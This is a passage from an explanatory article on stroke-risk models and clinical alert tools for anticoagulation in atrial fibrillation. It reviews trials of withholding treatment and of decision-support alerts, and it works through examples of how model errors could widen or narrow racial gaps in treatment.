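Only the bleeding that an anticoagulant adds is a reason to avoid it, but Mount Sinai describes the model as weighing the risk of stroke against the risk of major bleeding, whether or not the drug causes the bleeding. Suppose a patient has a yearly stroke risk of 2.5% without treatment and a yearly bleeding risk of 3.0%, which the drug would raise to 3.8%. Among 100 such patients, the drug would prevent 1.6 strokes and cause 0.8 bleeds each year, which favors treatment even if a bleed is as bad as a stroke. Comparing the 2.5% stroke risk with the 3.8% bleeding risk would instead suggest no treatment.

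Researchers can use past records to check whether the predicted risks match what happened under the care patients received, and to count how many treatment decisions the model would change. Vivek Reddy, one of the model's senior authors, made his hopes for it conditional on future randomized trials. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial of this or any other machine-learning stroke model for AF. A simple trial would enroll patients who would stop their anticoagulant under the model's recommendation, and randomize them to stop or continue it. If their stroke rate were 1% a year without the drug and 0.35% with it, about 5,000 patients followed for a year would usually be enough to detect the difference.

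### Trials of less treatment

The results of two recent trials differ on how safe it is to leave patients untreated. According to epocrates, researchers in South Korea randomized 1,803 adults with AF and an intermediate risk of stroke (average age 60) to a DOAC or no anticoagulant. Over two years, about one patient in the DOAC group (0.1%) and ten in the untreated group (1.1%) had an ischemic stroke or systemic embolism. Major bleeding was rare in both groups (0.3% and 0.5%, respectively).

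The event rate in that trial's untreated patients was about 0.55% a year, slightly below the break-even point of 0.65% in Winstén and colleagues' simulation, yet the treated patients did better. With so few events, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but the result is still a reason not to withdraw treatment merely because a model predicts a risk below 1% a year.

The ALONE-AF trial studied people who had undergone successful ablation at least a year earlier. Ablation scars small areas of the heart to block faulty signals. Patients who did not take an anticoagulant had fewer harmful events than those who did, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ALONE-AF, CUVIA-PRR and BEAT-PAROX-AF Hot Line Trials Offer New Data* (2025). Stopping anticoagulants can therefore be the better choice in a well-defined group. An accompanying editorial applied the finding to patients with an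 intermediate risk of stroke, a higher risk of bleeding and a left atrium that still works well.

REACT-AF is comparing intermittent with continuous anticoagulation. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, the plan is to randomize 5,350 people who have a history of AF but little of it now, and a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 1 to 4. Half stay on a DOAC continuously. The other half wear a smartwatch and take the drug only for 30 days after any AF episode longer than an hour.

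The trial tests whether the watch-guided approach is non-inferior (not worse by more than a preset margin) for a combined outcome of ischemic stroke, systemic embolism and death. Including deaths could hide some harm. If strokes doubled from 0.5% to 1.0% a year while deaths from other causes stayed at 2%, the combined rate would rise by only a fifth. Strokes will also need to be analyzed separately because most patients who had strokes in the earlier pacemaker study had little or no AF in the months beforehand, and a watch would have given them no warning.

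REACT-AF tests a fixed rule about recent AF and does not use a model to predict each participant's risk of stroke. The trial began in July 2023, and the trial-tracking site Syfrah gives July 2029 as the expected date for its main results. WhichTrial's *The Rhythm Evaluation for AntiCoagulaTion With Continuous Monitoring of Atrial Fibrillation* lists 93 sites and shows the trial as still recruiting.

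### Alerts for untreated patients

Most computer tools that researchers have tested in AF look for patients who qualify for an anticoagulant but have no prescription, and alert their doctors.

*A clinical decision support tool for improving adherence to guidelines* (Karlsson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that randomized all 43 primary care clinics in a Swedish county. In about half of them, a warning appeared when staff opened the record of an untreated patient with AF and a raised CHA2DS2-VASc score. The warning linked to a page showing the patient's risk factors and estimated yearly risk of stroke. After a year, 73.0% of eligible patients in the alert clinics and 71.2% in the other clinics had an anticoagulant, an adjusted difference of 1.6 percentage points (0.3 to 2.8).

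An increase of that size means about 125 more treated patients in the alert clinics. At an untreated risk of 3% a year, treating them would prevent two or three strokes, far too few to detect. The trial found no difference in strokes, TIAs and emboli (49 per 1,000 patients with alerts and 47 without). But the paper defines these rates to include only patients who started an anticoagulant during the study. Because they leave out strokes in people who stayed untreated, they could not have shown the main benefit of treating more people.

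Alerts had a larger effect on prescribing in a Boston hospital. Piazza, Hurwitz and colleagues (*Alert-based computerized decision support for high-risk hospitalized patients with atrial fibrillation*, 2019) studied 458 inpatients who were not on an anticoagulant. Ninety days later, 27.7% of those whose doctors had received an alert were taking an anticoagulant, compared with 17.1% of the others. In the alert group, 11.3% died or had a heart attack, stroke or embolism, versus 21.9% in the other group.

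The drop of 10.6 events per 100 patients is too large to be an effect of the drug. The alerts led to 10.6 more treated patients per 100, so every additional patient treated would have had to avoid an event within 90 days. Because the trial assigned patients by their attending doctor, the two groups may have differed from the start. A second trial at the same hospital, with 798 clinic patients, again found more prescribing (17.2% against 9.9%) but no drop in major cardiovascular events (2.8% against 2.5%).

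*Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines* (Amin, Ghaly and colleagues, 2024) pooled nine randomized trials with 25,573 patients. Patients in the decision-support groups were 6% more likely to get an anticoagulant, a difference that chance could explain (risk ratio 1.06, 0.98 to 1.14). The analysis also reports 89% fewer strokes, TIAs and emboli, but this figure is not credible because it counts no events among 8,935 patients in the decision-support groups. Of these, 8,292 were in Karlsson and colleagues' alert clinics, where doctors did record strokes.

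More intensive help for doctors has not clearly done better. An American team sent doctors electronic messages and monthly emails comparing their prescribing with their peers', and also taught them in person. The doctors felt more comfortable prescribing, but anticoagulation rates did not change significantly, according to I.M. Matters' *Intervention targeting clinicians did not increase anticoagulation use in patients with afib* (2020). In Australia, general practitioners received a specialist's advice on individual patients. The treatment rate was 4.6 percentage points higher, but this difference was also not statistically significant, according to *Supporting anticoagulant treatment decision making to optimise stroke prevention in complex patients*.

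The effects are small partly because many untreated patients have a reason for not taking an anticoagulant. In the trials that Amin and colleagues pooled, doctors cited bleeding risk for 21% of untreated patients, refusal for 13% and the risk of falls for 11%. *Gaps in guideline-recommended anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a study of an integrated health system, found that only a small proportion of untreated patients were both eligible and willing to start. A learned model that accounted for such reasons might reduce pointless alerts, but it cannot make unwilling patients want treatment.

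Piazza is planning a trial with 2,500 patients at American community clinics, using alerts that also help doctors assess and manage bleeding risk. The trial is expected to start on December 30, 2026 (Syfrah, 2024).

### Alerts and gaps between groups

An alert that works equally well for everyone should slightly narrow a gap in treatment, because a larger share of the less-treated group is untreated. In Medicare, 52.6% of White and 43.9% of Black patients with AF filled an anticoagulant prescription. If alerts led to treatment for a tenth of the untreated patients in each group, the gap would shrink from 8.7 to 7.8 percentage points. If a tenth of the untreated White patients but only 8% of the untreated Black patients started the drug, perhaps because fewer Black patients could afford it, the gap would grow to about 9.0 points.

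Trials like the first one in Boston are too small to tell these cases apart. If a tenth of that trial's 458 patients were Black, the estimated effect of the alert on their treatment would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

Evidence from other conditions suggests that doctors' responses may not be the main problem. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.8 million alerts in a New York health system. Doctors saw six or seven alerts per visit and acted on 15%. The same doctor's response to the same alert did not differ significantly by the patient's race. But relative to alerts about preventive care, alerts about medicines were less than half as common for Black patients as for White patients (ratio 0.45). Differences in illnesses and visits may explain part of this gap.

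An AF alert can appear only if the patient's record contains the diagnosis, and many records lack it. Patients who seldom see a doctor get few alerts of any kind. To check whether its alerts are fair, a hospital should therefore count the eligible patients who never triggered one, as well as the alerts that doctors ignored.

### Withdrawing and extending treatment

The consequences of a model's error depend on what doctors use the model for. If it underestimates a patient's stroke risk, her doctor may stop her anticoagulant, which removes protection she had, or may not start one, which leaves her risk unchanged but misses a chance to treat her.

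Two hypothetical groups each contain 1,000 patients, all with an untreated stroke risk of 3% a year and all suitable for an anticoagulant that prevents 65% of strokes. Doctors already treat 550 patients in group A and 450 in group B. A model wrongly labels 10% of group A and 20% of group B as low risk. One hospital uses the model to stop treatment in patients labelled low risk. Another uses it to identify untreated patients at high risk, and its doctors start treatment in a quarter of them.

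| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who lose the drug at the first hospital | 55 | 90 |
| Additional strokes a year | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Patients who gain the drug at the second hospital | 101 | 110 |
| Strokes prevented a year | 2.0 | 2.1 |

At the first hospital, the group that already had less treatment suffers more of the harm. At the second, both groups benefit about equally, even though the model makes twice as many errors in group B.

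If a model overestimates stroke risk in one group, that group will also be harmed, through needless prescriptions and more bleeds. At the earlier figure of 0.8 added major bleeds per 100 patients a year, 100 needless prescriptions cause about one major bleed a year, while wrongly stopping the drug in 100 patients from the example causes about two strokes. Patients whose stroke risk really is very low benefit from stopping, because they avoid bleeding and the cost of the drug. A model that recognized such patients in only one group would therefore be unfair to the other.

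A model used to withdraw anticoagulants could also make treatment rates more equal without helping undertreated patients. In the Medicare data, stopping the drug in one of every six treated White patients would close the gap with Black patients. A hospital should therefore track strokes and bleeds in each group as well as the treatment gap.

It is hard to predict which group would be harmed more by a model that recommends withdrawing anticoagulants. Unequal treatment in US training data would usually make the model underestimate White patients' risk more, but strokes missing from Black patients' records would have the opposite effect. The most useful check before a trial is to measure each group's stroke rate among untreated patients whom the model labels low risk. If the true rate among such Black patients were 0.5% a year, about 1,600 of them would have to be followed for a year to show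 with reasonable confidence that it was below 1%.
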